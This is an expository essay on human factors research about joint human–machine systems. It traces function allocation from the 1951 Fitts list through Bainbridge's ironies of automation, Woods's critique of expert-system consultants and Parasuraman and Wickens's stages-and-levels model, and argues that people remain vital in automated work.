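# Joint human–machine systems and the case for keeping people in automated work

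## How people and machines came to share control of work

A joint cognitive system is a person and a machine that pursue a goal together and that engineers design and judge as one system. Examples include a pilot and an autopilot, or a control-room operator and the computers that run a chemical plant. The idea comes from human factors, a field between psychology and engineering that studies how people work with equipment. It is one answer to what people should still do as machines become able to do more of a job, and whether the job needs people at all, which researchers in the field have been asking since about 1950.

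*Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's design standard, defines automation as a device or system performing on its own a function that a person used to perform. Someone has to decide which functions to automate and on what grounds, a decision engineers call function allocation.

### The Fitts list

The best-known attempt to make function allocation scientific came from air traffic control. In 1950 the US Air Navigation Development Board funded ten psychologists, with Paul Fitts of Ohio State University as their editor, to plan research for the future traffic-control system. *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Henneman and colleagues, 1951) set out four roles that people might have in that system. It might run by itself, with or without people monitoring it. People might perform a few critical functions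 and leave the rest to machinery. Or they might stay in control, helped by better displays and computers.

*Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (1951) compared people with machines to help planners choose between them. Six of its eleven statements favoured people and five favoured the machines of the time. According to the report, people were better at detecting faint lights and sounds, improvising and exercising judgement, while machines were better at repetitive routine work and at doing many things at once. The report's discussion of the list notes that the human eye can see the flare of a match 15 miles away on a dark night. But pilots whom experimenters had blindfolded and disoriented took an average of 1.55 seconds to begin levelling the aircraft once they could see their instruments. An autopilot would start much sooner.

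Later writers nicknamed the Fitts list MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at", and many read it as a rule for giving each task to whichever side does it better. But Fitts and his colleagues admitted that some of their statements were little better than informed opinion, and that they could not foresee what engineers might one day build. One entry is now plainly out of date. It credited people alone with inductive reasoning, the step from many cases to a general principle, and machine-learning programs now do a good deal of that. Mol, Prendergast and colleagues returned to the list in *Fitts' List Revisited* (2025), for an experiment in which a person and a robot share a physical task. Researchers have also disputed whether work can be divided this way at all, with Woods among the critics.

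People cite the list far more often than the warnings around it. Fitts and colleagues thought people were poor monitors because their attention fades over long stretches of inactivity, and they urged great caution before assuming that a person could watch a complex automatic machine and take over when it broke down. A controller who steps in has to know the current traffic and what it was shortly before. A pilot who relies on the autopilot may lose some skill in flying by hand. Fitts and colleagues proposed having machines monitor people instead, for example with equipment that would stop a controller from assigning two aircraft to the same block of space. Morris Viteles, who chaired the committee behind the work, conceded in his foreword that some readers would question this low view of human monitors, and he thought research could settle the matter.

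*The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) quotes Fitts as regretting that engineers had perfected their machines and hardly tried to improve the worker. But the words come from an early nineteenth-century mechanics textbook, which Viteles quoted in the foreword as an example of the older outlook that psychologists were abandoning. He set against it the principle that "machines should be made for men; not men forcibly adapted to machines."

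### Leaving the operator the rest

Many designers skipped the comparison. They automated whatever they could at a profit and left the rest to the operator. Designers can follow this left-over practice without a theory of what people are good at, because they only have to judge what the machine cannot yet do.

The operator is left with an odd mixture of tasks. Some are trivial, such as sweeping the floor or loading a conveyor belt, where a machine would cost more than it saved. Others are too rare or irregular for the designer to specify, or even imagine. Nobody has asked whether these tasks together make a job that a person can do well.

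Lee and Seppelt report in *Human Factors in Automation Design* that a cargo ship or oil tanker can now sail with as few as 8 to 12 people, where forty years earlier it needed 30 to 40. But the automation mostly helps on the open ocean, where the work was already easy. Work in port is as hard as before, and there are fewer people to do it. Researchers call automation clumsy when it makes easy tasks easier and hard tasks harder. Another example is the flight management computer in an airliner, which saves pilots effort in level cruise but has to be programmed while they are preparing to land.

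### Supervisory control

As computers spread through plants and cockpits, operators stopped moving the controls themselves. Instead, they set goals for an automatic system, monitored it and intervened when necessary. Engineers call this arrangement supervisory control. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES) describes the supervisor's work as planning the automatic operation, programming the computer, monitoring, diagnosing problems and intervening if needed, and learning from experience.

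Remote manipulation gave engineers an early reason to work this way. A distant operator reacts too slowly to stop a mechanical hand from dropping what it holds, so a computer near the hand has to make the fast corrections. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, worked the idea out for vehicles that search the seabed and recover objects from it. They drew up a table of ten levels of automation, running from a person who does everything to a computer that does everything. The original fills three pages. Most people know it from condensed versions like the one that GSAW (2020), a workshop on spacecraft ground systems, presented. Compressed a little further, it runs:

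| Level | Who does what |
|---|---|
| 1 | The person does the whole task. |
| 2–3 | The computer lists options; at level 3 it also suggests one. |
| 4 | The computer selects an action and the person decides whether to perform it. |
| 5 | The computer selects an action and performs it if the person approves. |
| 6 | The computer performs the action unless the person stops it within a set time. |
| 7–9 | The computer acts and informs the person afterwards: always (7), on request (8), or only if its program calls for it (9). |
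| 10 | The computer does the whole task without the person. |

The step from level 5 to level 6 matters more than its place in the middle of the scale suggests. At level 5 the machine acts only if the person agrees, but at level 6 it acts unless the person objects in time, so someone who is busy with something else has in effect agreed. The scale barely covers automation that only gathers or analyses information, a gap that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens later filled with a four-stage model.

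For the time being, the two engineers favoured modest computer help, with people keeping the higher-level planning and decisions. They did not urge anyone to adopt full automation. In 1978, nobody had a robot that could do one-off undersea jobs alone, or understood how to build one.

By the early 1980s, supervisory jobs were common in industry. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described operators with "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do."

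### The ironies of automation

In 1979 a serious reactor accident occurred at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and investigators found that operator errors had contributed to it. Strauch (2017), in *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years*, recalls that managers, designers and regulators then called for human operators to be removed from such systems. Bainbridge (1983), a psychologist at University College London who studied process plants, explained in *Ironies of Automation* why that would not work. She used "irony" to mean an arrangement that produces the opposite of what one would expect from it.

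Her argument begins with a designer who thinks operators are unreliable and inefficient and wants to eliminate them. But designers also make errors, which can be a major source of trouble once the plant is running. Such a designer also still leaves the operator every task he could not work out how to automate, which repeats the left-over practice, this time out of distrust. In a highly automated plant, the operator's two main duties are to monitor the automatic system and to take over, or call someone more experienced, when it fails.

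Taking over from automation requires manual skill. An experienced operator can move a process to a new setting with few actions, and the output goes smoothly to its new level. An inexperienced operator makes the output swing above and below the target. This skill fades without use, so a veteran who has spent years watching the automation may have become inexperienced at manual control. When operators have to take over, something has probably gone wrong and the process needs unusual handling, so they need to be more skilled and less busy than average.

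Taking over from an automated system also requires knowledge, which fades without use. People recall easily what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing what follows. They do not retain classroom teaching without practice. Bainbridge reported a worry that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would not have those skills. Operators also need to know what the plant is doing at that moment. Manual operators would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process, but an operator who has to act at once has no time to do this.

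Lisanne Bainbridge thought a person could not monitor an automated system properly, even though monitoring looks like the simpler of the operator's duties. She cited N. H. Mackworth's vigilance experiments to argue that even a highly motivated person cannot watch a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. An automatic alarm can watch instead, but somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making the operator keep a log does not solve the problem, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A more serious problem is that the owners installed the computer because it does the job better than the operator, and now they ask the operator to check that it is doing the job well. The computer works faster than he can follow and weighs more factors than he can. If the owners brought it in because human judgement was inadequate, it is hard to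 see how human judgement could decide when to overrule it.

Her remedies are mostly expensive. A plant that can stop cheaply and simply should shut itself down. Failures that unfold within seconds need a reliable automatic response. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the plant. For slower failures, operators need practice, either through a short period of hands-on control in every shift or on a simulator. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has foreseen, so the training has to teach general strategies. She called it perhaps the final irony that the most successful automatic systems, which hardly ever need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training their operators.

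Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" is mainly an argument, and some of its evidence is slight. To illustrate how operators feel about losing skill, she cites one unnamed plant, where they switched the process to manual on the night shift unless management was present. Good measurements of how fast skill fades came later. Her half-hour limit on effective monitoring rests on the same Mackworth studies that Fitts and colleagues had cited in 1951, so her agreement with them about human monitors is weaker support than it looks. Her view of monitoring had firmer support from Wickens and Kessel, who had found, as Strauch recounts, that people noticed failures better when they controlled a system by hand than when they monitored an automatic one. She also reported work by Ephrath and Young that complicates her case. People did better by hand when they managed a single control loop, but better with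 an autopilot in the more complex setting of a cockpit simulator.

### Workload, awareness and cognitive engineering

To test claims like these, researchers needed ways to describe how automation affects people. One was mental workload, which is how much of a person's limited attention and thinking capacity a task takes up. Another was situation awareness, which is a person's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. The operators who came in early for their shift were building up this awareness.

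Lee and Seppelt describe how the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* ran aground after losing its satellite positioning signal. The navigation system began estimating the ship's position from its speed and heading instead. For more than 24 hours, the crew followed an electronic chart that showed the ship on course while the error grew. The crew did not act on signs from boats in the area, lights on the shore or the changed colour of the water over the shoals.

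Automation that lightens people's workload does not always reduce their awareness, so a designer cannot infer one from a measurement of the other. In his part of *Human-Automation Interaction Research* by Hancock, Jagacinski and colleagues (2013), Wickens notes that people remember an action less well if they did not come up with it themselves, which is one reason to expect awareness to fall along with workload. But he also thinks this simple trade-off is overstated, and at least one experiment supports him. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, thirty people ran a simulated control task with various parts of it automated. When the computer chose among the options, they had a lower workload and greater awareness, although performance improved only slightly.

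By the 1980s some researchers were calling their work cognitive engineering. They studied how people perceive, reason and decide on the job, and tried to design machines and tasks to suit. One of them, David Woods, was working in 1985 at Westinghouse, which built nuclear power plants. Companies were then starting to sell expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists to problems such as diagnosing a fault. People already had difficulty checking the control actions of machines that were supposed to perform better than they did, and because expert systems gave advice, they now had the same difficulty checking diagnoses.

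The experimental psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens wrote "Humans: Still Vital After All These Years of Automation" for the fiftieth anniversary of the journal *Human Factors* in 2008. They could draw on three decades of experiments, many of them run after Woods made his case.

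## Woods's argument for designing the person and the machine as one system

In *Cognitive Technologies*, a 1985 article for *AI Magazine*, Woods argued that engineers should design and evaluate the person and the program together. Builders of expert systems at the time mostly judged a program by how often its answers were right. Woods did not object to building better machines, but he thought this measure was incomplete because a person still has to decide what to do about the answer, and can decide badly even with a good program.

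### What a cognitive system is

The vocabulary came from his 1983 paper with Hollnagel, *Cognitive systems engineering* (reprinted as Hollnagel and Woods, 1999), which defines a cognitive system as an adaptive system that plans and changes its actions using knowledge about itself and its environment. Flach (2017), in *Engineering ‘Cognitive Systems’*, quotes their longer definition, which adds that such a system pursues goals and can view a problem in more than one way. It is also both "data driven" and "concept driven", meaning that it responds to incoming data, but its expectations also steer where it looks and how it interprets what it finds. A thermostat, for example, would not meet most of these criteria.

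People pass easily. Hollnagel and Woods thought machines might pass too, and they were certain that a person and a machine, taken as a whole, do. That last claim is close to true by definition, since the whole includes a person, but Woods also made a claim about performance that could turn out to be false. He held that the arrangement of the two parts largely determines how well the pair does, so an engineer cannot predict the result by adding up what each part can do alone. Flach compares this to a sports team, which is more than a collection of players.

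Flach also reports Hollnagel's point that "cognitive systems engineering" can mean either ordinary systems engineering with some psychology added or the engineering of cognitive systems. Under the first meaning, engineers design the machine and then make allowances for its user. Hollnagel and Woods intended the second, in which engineers treat the person and the machine as one system to be designed.

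Woods concluded that anyone who installs a program to help people make decisions has designed a joint cognitive system, perhaps without noticing. So he imagined a program whose designer had thought only about the program, and worked out what kind of joint system would result.

### The hypothetical computer consultant

Woods imagines a computer consultant that diagnoses problems. The user starts a session, and the program runs through its questions while the user finds the data and types them in. The program then displays a solution, or a list of possible solutions ranked by likelihood. Some versions also display a justification on request. The user then acts on the solution or overrides it.

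Woods left readers to judge how typical this was, but he said that people had built expert systems along these lines and that there was considerable commercial pressure to build more. As an example of the standard these builders used, he cited a 1979 evaluation of a program that selected antimicrobial drugs.

His first complaint is that the program, rather than the user, runs the session. Designers usually leave the user to collect the data the program needs from the outside world and then carry out the decision, much as plant designers left operators whatever they had not automated. Woods argued that the designer is using the human as an interface between the machine and its environment, whereas most people would describe the program's screen as an interface between the user and the machine.

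Woods cited research as evidence that this kind of machine control can seriously harm the performance of both the user and the whole system. He drew on work on job stress among people at video display terminals, an evaluation of a steel strip mill run by the Dutch company Hoogovens, and a study of structured office jobs done through computers. Expecting similar harm from a program that dictates the order of a diagnosis is reasonable, but in 1985 it was an extrapolation, because none of the people studied was using an expert system.

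Designers had noticed that users often would not follow good programs, and they tended to treat this as a problem with the users. Langlotz and Shortliffe, who worked on medical consultation programs, observed in 1983 that excellent decisions do not guarantee acceptance. One proposed solution was to package the program with useful extras such as electronic forms and standard reports. Mulsant and Servan-Schreiber suggested letting physicians enter the facts they considered important, even if the program made no use of them. Woods italicized that last condition. He thought users' reluctance was very often a symptom of bad design, such as a program that controls the whole exchange, but he gave no figures on how often.

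Even a willing user may not know what the program's solution is. If it displays three possible faults with scores of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.1, the user may not know whether to act on the most likely fault or on a less likely one that would do more damage. Woods also pointed out that many programs calculated such scores by unusual methods, which made them useful only for ranking. A score of 0.8 meant that the program ranked that fault above the one at 0.4, not that it was twice as likely. The display did not indicate this to users.

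### Responsibility without authority

The user is responsible for the outcome and has the authority to overrule the machine, at least in principle. Woods doubted that this authority was real, because the program offers a finished solution that the user can only accept or reject. He called this a responsibility–authority double bind and expected people to escape it in one of two ways. Some would always reject the machine's output, finding or inventing reasons to consider it unreliable. Others would stop deciding and accept the output whatever the circumstances, because the consequences for them of a mistaken override would be too serious.

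Following the machine can be a sensible choice even for a user who thinks it is probably wrong. Suppose that overriding a correct answer would bring the user nine times as much harm, in damage or blame, as following a wrong one. Let *p* be the user's estimate of the chance that the machine is wrong. If the harm from following a wrong answer counts as 1, the expected harm is *p* from following the machine and 9(1 − *p*) from overriding it. Overriding has the lower expected harm only if *p* is above 0.9, so a user who is 80 per cent sure that the machine is wrong would still do as it recommends. The figures are invented, but any workplace that punishes overrides more than obedience raises the threshold in the same way.

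Woods contrasted computer consultants with human specialists. When people refer a problem to a human specialist, they generally hand over authority and responsibility together, and the specialist becomes the main problem solver. A computer consultant takes over most of the problem-solving but none of the responsibility.

There was some evidence for the double bind. Woods cited Fitter and Sime (1980) for non-AI decision aids, and the Hoogovens strip mill for control automation designed without regard for the operator's new role as a supervisor. He did not say how common the problem was in either setting. Woods predicted that expert systems would produce it too, which I think was plausible because they gave the user the same choice of accepting or rejecting the machine's output.

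### Catching the machine's mistakes

If the user does have real authority, their job is to let the right answers through and stop the wrong ones. Woods asked how good people are at this and admitted that very little was known. Performance depends on how well the user can tell right answers from wrong ones and on how much evidence they demand before rejecting an answer. The double bind distorts how much evidence they demand, so a user who is good at spotting errors may still let them through.

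Woods proposed investigating a few ways people might spot a machine's errors. An answer might look odd for that type of problem, or the user might have learned that the machine usually goes wrong in a certain situation. He also noted that developers relied heavily on human experts to find and correct a program's errors while building it. After that, the task fell to whoever was using the program, and nobody knew how much expertise that person needed.

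Woods cites a complaint by Finegold (1984) about software for designing integrated circuits. The program is built to do the whole layout itself, but it leaves five wires for the engineer to connect. The engineer doesn't know why the program placed the parts where it did or why it couldn't connect the remaining wires, so he has to think through the entire problem from the beginning. This is an anecdote, but it illustrates well how a program can do nearly all of a job and still save its user very little thought.

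Filtering answers takes skill, and Woods worried that users would lose that skill if they no longer solved problems themselves. His argument extends Bainbridge's from manual control to diagnosis. But he put most of it as questions. For example, he asked whether keeping a person in the loop improves the handling of faults, and cited Ephrath and Young, whose results were mixed. For the worry about skill, he cited the Hoogovens report, which he had already used to support two other claims in the article.

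Good explanations might help users keep their skill, but Woods had seen commercial developers reluctant to provide them. An explanation was often the chain of rules that led to the answer, and a competitor who collected enough of these chains could copy the product. Some developers also feared that an employee who learned diagnosis from the program would leave and compete with the company.

### Two opinions or two kinds of knowledge

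A conscientious user might solve the problem independently and then compare answers with the machine. Woods called this a redundant arrangement, by analogy with engineers installing a second pump in case the first fails. Redundancy works well against random failures but much less well against a shared weakness, such as a design fault in both pumps. To guard against that, engineers use diverse equipment, which does the job in a different way.

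The same holds for people and programs. If a user learned diagnosis from the experts whose rules went into the program, the two may well make the same mistakes. If they disagree, one of them is wrong, but the comparison doesn't show which. Woods left open whether redundant or diverse arrangements would be more reliable overall, but he thought redundancy could suit some problems, such as human inconsistency or lapses of memory.

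Woods was more confident that designers underestimated users. They assumed the user was a novice who needed an expert's answer, which he thought was almost never true. In most work, he argued, the person and the machine each have part of the relevant expertise, and the parts overlap. No specialist can keep up with a whole field, so somebody has to combine what different specialists know and apply it to each case.

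Because of this view, Woods wanted to measure the performance of the person and the machine together, and he thought they should do better than either could alone. The developers of the imaginary consultant, by contrast, would call it effective if the machine was usually right. A pair can meet Woods's standard only if the person contributes something the machine lacks and the design lets that contribution affect the decision. Experiments can test whether pairs meet the standard, but they can't prove it is the right one, because it is a choice of what to aim for.

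Woods predicted that his imaginary consultant and its user would probably do no better than the machine alone, and might do worse. He could cite mathematical work with Robert Sorkin that modeled an automatic monitor and a person making decisions in series. In these models, the person could make the result considerably better or worse, depending on the workload and how readily the machine raised an alarm. This showed that the danger was possible, but not how often real users would run into it.

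### Good and bad advice between people

To find out what a better consultant would be like, Woods turned to research on human advisers. Alty and Coombs had published two studies in 1980 of university advisory services for computer users. In the unsatisfactory meetings, the adviser behaved much like the computer consultant. He kept firm control, asked for specific information, thought about it and gave a solution, saying little about how he had reached it.

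These advisers usually solved a problem, but often it was only the user's immediate one, and they gave little help with working out what the underlying problem was. For example, someone might ask why a program rejects a data file and leave with a corrected file, when a different program would have suited the research better.

In the more successful meetings, an experienced computer user with a task from his own field shared control of the conversation with a specialist in the local computer system. Each stepped outside his own subject to work out which facts mattered, and a better understanding of the problem led them to a suitable method.

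Woods concluded that good advice helps people to form and correct a plan. An adviser should be able to answer questions such as what an action would do, what side effects it would have, and what has to be in place beforehand. The meetings are the best evidence in the article for his positive proposals, but they have two weaknesses. The successful ones involved experienced users, whose experience may explain part of the success that Woods attributed to shared control. They were also conversations between people, so designers still had to find out whether a program that shared control would bring the same benefit.

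### Starting from the bottleneck

In Woods's remedy, the designer studies the existing work to find which part of it is holding performance back before anyone chooses a technology. He wrote that it is not enough to observe that even experts diagnose less well than one would like and then build a machine for diagnosis. Experts can fall short for different reasons, and each calls for a different kind of help.

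Woods and others had found in studies that some operators fixate, settling on an explanation early and no longer considering alternatives. Woods did not claim to know whether a machine that presents its own answer would widen the search or give the operator one more thing to fixate on. Other operators had trouble finding and combining the right data for the situation, and they might do better with a display that drew attention to those data. Others reasoned poorly about whether one event would have happened without another. A designer who does not analyze the operators' difficulties may build an excellent solution to the wrong problem, which Woods, borrowing a term, called an error of the third kind.

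Sometimes the analysis favours full automation. Woods considered an automated decision system a viable solution when the problem with a job was a dangerous environment. He objected to automating a decision simply because the technology for it existed.

For other cases he described two kinds of system that researchers were starting to build. In a critiquing system, the user proposes a plan and the program comments on it. Miller's ATTENDING (1983), for example, critiqued a physician's plan for managing a patient. The other kind was a graphic display of the problem's structure, which let users see the current state and what their actions would affect. Both could alert users to missing preconditions, relevant information, side effects and follow-up actions.

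In this arrangement the user is in charge and the program works more like a member of staff. This takes more design work, because the program needs knowledge of the user's goals and plans as well as of the subject. Flach quotes a warning from Jens Rasmussen, a Danish control engineer who helped found the field. To support operators, a designer has to predict how they will make a decision, and if the prediction is wrong, the operators may be worse off than with the old system.

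At least some evidence from neighbouring fields supported Woods's criticisms of the computer consultant, but his remedy was mostly a proposal. He reported no trial in which a critiquing system outperformed a program that gave answers.

### One diagnostic tool, built two ways

Langlotz and Shortliffe adapted an existing consultation program to critique users' plans, so a consultation program and a critiquing program can share much of their knowledge. A hypothetical case from a chemical plant shows how the two designs differ.

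A meter shows that too little cooling water is flowing through a pump. The diagnostic program contains these rules:

- The usual cause of low flow is a clogged strainer, the filter in front of the pump.
- A clogged strainer lowers the pressure at the pump's inlet.
- A faulty meter can show low flow while the inlet pressure is normal.
- The standby pump must be running before anyone stops the main pump.
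- After cleaning the strainer, someone must let the air out of the pump before restarting it.

The strainer is in fact clean. A fitter replaced the meter that morning and set it up wrongly. The operator saw him at work but has not made the connection.

If the program is designed to give answers, it requests the flow and the inlet pressure. The pressure gauge is out by the pump, so the operator enters "unknown". The program then defaults to the usual cause, listing "clogged strainer" first and "faulty meter" further down. None of its questions are about recent maintenance. If the operator accepts the answer, he interrupts the cooling to clean a strainer that is already clean. If he rejects it and is wrong, there will be a record that he ignored the correct diagnosis.

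When the program is built as a critic, it waits for the operator's assessment. The operator also suspects the strainer, and enters a plan to stop the pump and clean it. The program checks the plan against the same rules. It displays a note that a clogged strainer should have lowered the inlet pressure, which nobody has read, and that a faulty meter could produce the same flow reading. It also warns that the standby pump is not running and reminds him to let the air out. The operator sends a colleague to read the gauge. The pressure is normal, and the operator now remembers the fitter.

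Neither version has information about the fitter, but the critic helps because it directs the operator to a check that makes his own knowledge useful. He can also test the critic's comment by reading a gauge, whereas a score of 0.8 gives him nothing to check.

The critic has drawbacks too. It works only if the operator can come up with a plan and has enough time to do so. If the pump would be ruined within thirty seconds, an automatic shutdown would be better, as Bainbridge had said of fast failures in general. And if the real cause is not in the critic's rules, it may display no warning, which the operator could easily take for approval.

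### The wider idea in the later books

Hollnagel and Woods developed the idea in two books, both titled *Joint Cognitive Systems*. The first, from 2005, is mainly theory and mainly by Hollnagel. The second, from 2006, covers practical cases and has Woods as its principal author. By then they had dropped the requirement that a cognitive system manipulate symbols. Bade's review of both books, *Cognitive systems* (2008), quotes their new definition of a cognitive system as one that can change its behaviour on the basis of experience to achieve "anti-entropic ends", which roughly means keeping order despite disturbances. The University of St Andrews' handbook page *Cognitive Systems Engineering* defines it as a system that can control what it does, which covers most living organisms and some machines.

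The definition of a joint system also became broader. Sanderson (2017) explains in *Understanding Cognitive Work* that the 2005 book defines it as one cognitive system plus at least one other cognitive system, object or rule that the first uses in its work. An organisation or a group of machines can be a joint cognitive system. This makes the concept useful for studying a whole hospital ward or control room, but it makes Woods's old criterion harder to apply. For example, a cook with a recipe seems to qualify, but it makes little sense to ask whether the two outperform the recipe alone.

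Hollnagel and Woods now wrote about "co-agency" instead of "interaction" because "interaction" suggests two separate parties exchanging messages across an interface, and they wanted to study what the parties accomplish together. They also distinguished two relations a person can have with a tool. In an embodiment relation, the tool extends what the person can do, and the person experiences the world through it. In a hermeneutic relation, the tool interprets the world for the person, who may then know only what appears on the screen. The relation with the computer consultant of 1985 is clearly hermeneutic. The relation with the graphic displays Woods had recommended could be hermeneutic too, if operators see the plant only as the designer chose to draw it.

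Hollnagel and Woods also grew more doubtful about machines that adapt to people. In 1983 they had asked designers to match the machine's built-in image of the operator to real operators. In 2005 they argued that machines modeled their users poorly and probably would for the foreseeable future, so adaptive interfaces would work only in narrow, well-understood jobs. That was a forecast about the technology of the time, and the argument for co-agency does not depend on it.

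The 2006 book also proposed general "laws" of joint cognitive systems. One, "It's not cooperation, if either you do it all or I do it all," restates the complaint about the computer consultant. According to another, the law of stretched systems, organisations use any improvement to work harder or faster. If a critiquing program saved operators an hour a day, their managers might give them another unit to run, and the operators would have no more time to think than before.

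According to Sanderson, these researchers gather evidence by observing people at work or by building "staged worlds", simulations that keep the important features of a real job. In one such study, Smith and colleagues (2013) gave experienced and less experienced paramedics a simulated patient whose apparent heart attack was in fact a blocked artery in the lung. Studies like this are good at showing how experts revise a diagnosis, but less suited to showing that one way of dividing work beats another, which usually takes a controlled comparison. The laws are generalisations from many such cases. Sanderson reports that the researchers call them "optional", meaning that designers can ignore them but cannot avoid the consequences.

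Researchers still use the concept, now often for people who work with AI. Saariluoma, Myllylä and Cañas (2026), in *Metascience of Content-Based Cognitive Ergonomics*, give the example of a driver whose car has lane warnings and automatic distance control. The driver and these systems form a single unit that drives the car. They want people to judge the results in light of the "common responsibilities" of the agents involved. Woods's double bind arose because the person alone was responsible for the answer the machine produced.

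## Parasuraman and Wickens on how much to automate and why people still matter

Woods wanted designers to start with whatever was holding the work back, but he had no general procedure for deciding how much of the job to give to the machine. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) proposed one in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale from 1978 had rated a whole task with a single number. The new model divides a task into four stages, each with its own level of automation.

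They started from the view that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity", and that it can create new work for people, who have to coordinate with the machine. Woods had argued much the same, but the two camps differed over whether designers could usefully address the problem by breaking the work into parts.

### Four stages, each with its own level

The stages are acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Di Flumeri, De Crescenzio and colleagues (2019), in *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation*, illustrate them with an air traffic controller's work. The second column below follows their account, and the other two give examples of what a designer might choose.

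| Stage | The controller's work | Little automation | A lot of automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Collecting radar positions, flight plans and weather reports | The screen shows every aircraft. | The screen shows only the aircraft that the computer selects. |
| Analysing information | Combining these to see how the traffic will develop | The controller estimates whether two paths will cross. | The computer predicts conflicts and highlights them. |
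| Choosing an action | Settling each aircraft's speed, heading and altitude | The computer lists possible instructions. | The computer picks one. |
| Carrying it out | Getting the pilots to follow the instructions | The controller speaks to each pilot by radio. | The computer transmits the instructions. |

A system can have a high level of automation at one stage and a low level at another. When an autopilot flies a heading, it does nearly all of the work of carrying out a decision the pilot has made. A collision alarm does the analysis and leaves the decision and the manoeuvre to the pilot. The 1978 scale would give each system a single number from 1 to 10, which would not show how they differ.

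Researchers also combine stage and level into a degree of automation, which is higher when the machine does more of the work at a given stage or works at a later stage. Slides hosted by NASA give examples from the cockpit. A display that shows only the most likely threat has a higher level of automation than one that shows all nearby aircraft. At the decision stage, a low-level system offers the pilot options, while a high-level system tells the pilot to climb and sometimes performs the climb itself. Some designs are hard to rank this way. For example, it is unclear whether a computer that filters all the information but never suggests a manoeuvre has a higher degree of automation than one that always suggests a manoeuvre but filters nothing.

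### Checking the effects on people first

The designer picks a stage to automate and a provisional level of automation, then estimates how this would affect the people working with it. Parasuraman and colleagues made these effects the primary criteria. In a companion paper, *Designing automation for human use* (online 2010), Parasuraman considers four: mental workload, situation awareness, complacency and skill degradation. Complacency here means checking an automatic system less than its reliability warrants.

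Suppose a designer is considering a computer that finds conflicts between aircraft and issues the turns to resolve them. The controller's workload would probably fall in ordinary traffic, but it might rise in heavy traffic, when the controller has to work out what both the computer and the aircraft are doing. The controller's awareness of the traffic would probably suffer, since the computer would choose the turns. After a few months without a mistake, the controller might stop checking them. A controller who rarely resolves a conflict by hand will also get slower at it. The designer might therefore choose a lower level of automation, where the computer proposes a turn and the controller approves it, and then assess the same four effects again.

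The designer then applies the secondary criteria, which include the automation's reliability and the consequences of a wrong decision or action. The companion paper adds how easily the new part fits in with the rest of the system. These criteria come second but can still be decisive. An aid that misses one conflict in twenty is no use for separating aircraft, however much it reduces the controller's workload. The order matters because a designer who began with reliability might also stop there and automate every function that a machine could perform reliably, which would come close to the old practice of leaving the operator whatever remained.

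Parasuraman and colleagues described their model as an objective basis for choosing what to automate and how far. That seems too strong. Every designer would work through the same list of effects, but the model provides no way to weigh them against each other. If a design greatly reduces workload but slightly reduces awareness, two careful designers could disagree about whether to build it. Parasuraman recognised part of this difficulty in the companion paper, where he called for researchers to combine the qualitative framework with quantitative models. Critics have gone further. Jamieson and Skraaning agree with David Kaber's suggestion that such models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems.

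### Why decisions call for more caution

The three authors were more willing to automate information than decisions, particularly where a wrong decision could do serious harm. For example, a computer might wrongly predict that two aircraft will come too close together. If it only highlights them, the controller looks, sees that one is about to level off, and carries on, losing only a few seconds. If the computer also proposes a turn, the controller has to judge both the prediction and the turn, and in busy traffic the easiest thing is to approve it. If the computer sends the turn directly to the aircraft, that aircraft may be heading towards a third one before anyone has checked.

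The prediction is equally wrong in each case, but a person has fewer chances to catch the error as the machine does more of the later stages. Choosing an action also keeps a person practised and aware of what is going on. For example, somebody who has just turned an aircraft knows where it is going and why.

Still, bad information can do as much damage as a bad decision. The crew of the *Royal Majesty* made their own decisions, but from a chart that was wrong. A cockpit display that shows only the most likely threat in effect filters out all the other aircraft, and the pilot cannot check that choice because they are not on the screen. A modest decision aid, such as a list of possible turns beside a full picture of the traffic, may be safer. When a failure unfolds within seconds, a person may not have time to choose anything.

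Employers may not share this caution about automating decisions. In *An Occupational Safety and Health Perspective on Human in Control and AI*, Niehaus, Hartwig and colleagues (2022) used a large survey of workers in Germany to study software and production machines that give people instructions. They found that much of the automation was at the decision stage, while people still carried out the actions. An example would be a warehouse program that chooses the next shelf and leaves a worker to fetch the box. Such a program resembles the computer consultant that Woods complained about.

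Niehaus and colleagues recommend using AI mainly to help employees gather and process information and make decisions. Their survey focuses on health and on how much control workers have over their own jobs, so it does not show that machines that give orders lead to more errors. They also found no consistent link between the degree of automation and workers' wellbeing.

### What "still vital" could mean

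In "Humans: Still Vital After All These Years of Automation" (2008), Parasuraman and Wickens reviewed three areas of research. The first was the stages and levels of automation, where they found that automating analysis and automating decisions have different benefits and drawbacks, which designers have to weigh. The second was alerts and advice. They distinguished compliance, which is acting when the machine raises an alarm, from reliance, which is neither acting nor checking when it is silent. Both depend on how the designer balances false alarms against missed events. The third was adaptive automation, in which the level of automation changes during the work.

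Parasuraman and Wickens concluded that three decades of experiments had produced a strong science base for designing automated systems, and that it applied to most current and future ones. Despite the paper's title, this is a claim about what designers can learn from research, not a prediction that every future system will need people. Experiments on how people work with automation would be a poor basis for that prediction. They can show that one arrangement suits an operator better than another, but testing whether the operator is necessary requires running the system without one.

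Mica Endsley, who developed the concept of situation awareness, has made a bolder claim than Parasuraman and Wickens did in 2008. *On the road to autonomy, remember the operator* (2016) reports her view that people will still have to oversee, direct and intervene in autonomous systems "for the foreseeable future", in cars, cybersecurity, space exploration and cargo delivery. Better machines could prove that forecast wrong, but the 2008 conclusion would still hold, though perhaps for fewer systems.

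"Vital" can mean that people are still present in automated systems, that the systems do worse without them, or that someone has to be accountable for what happens.

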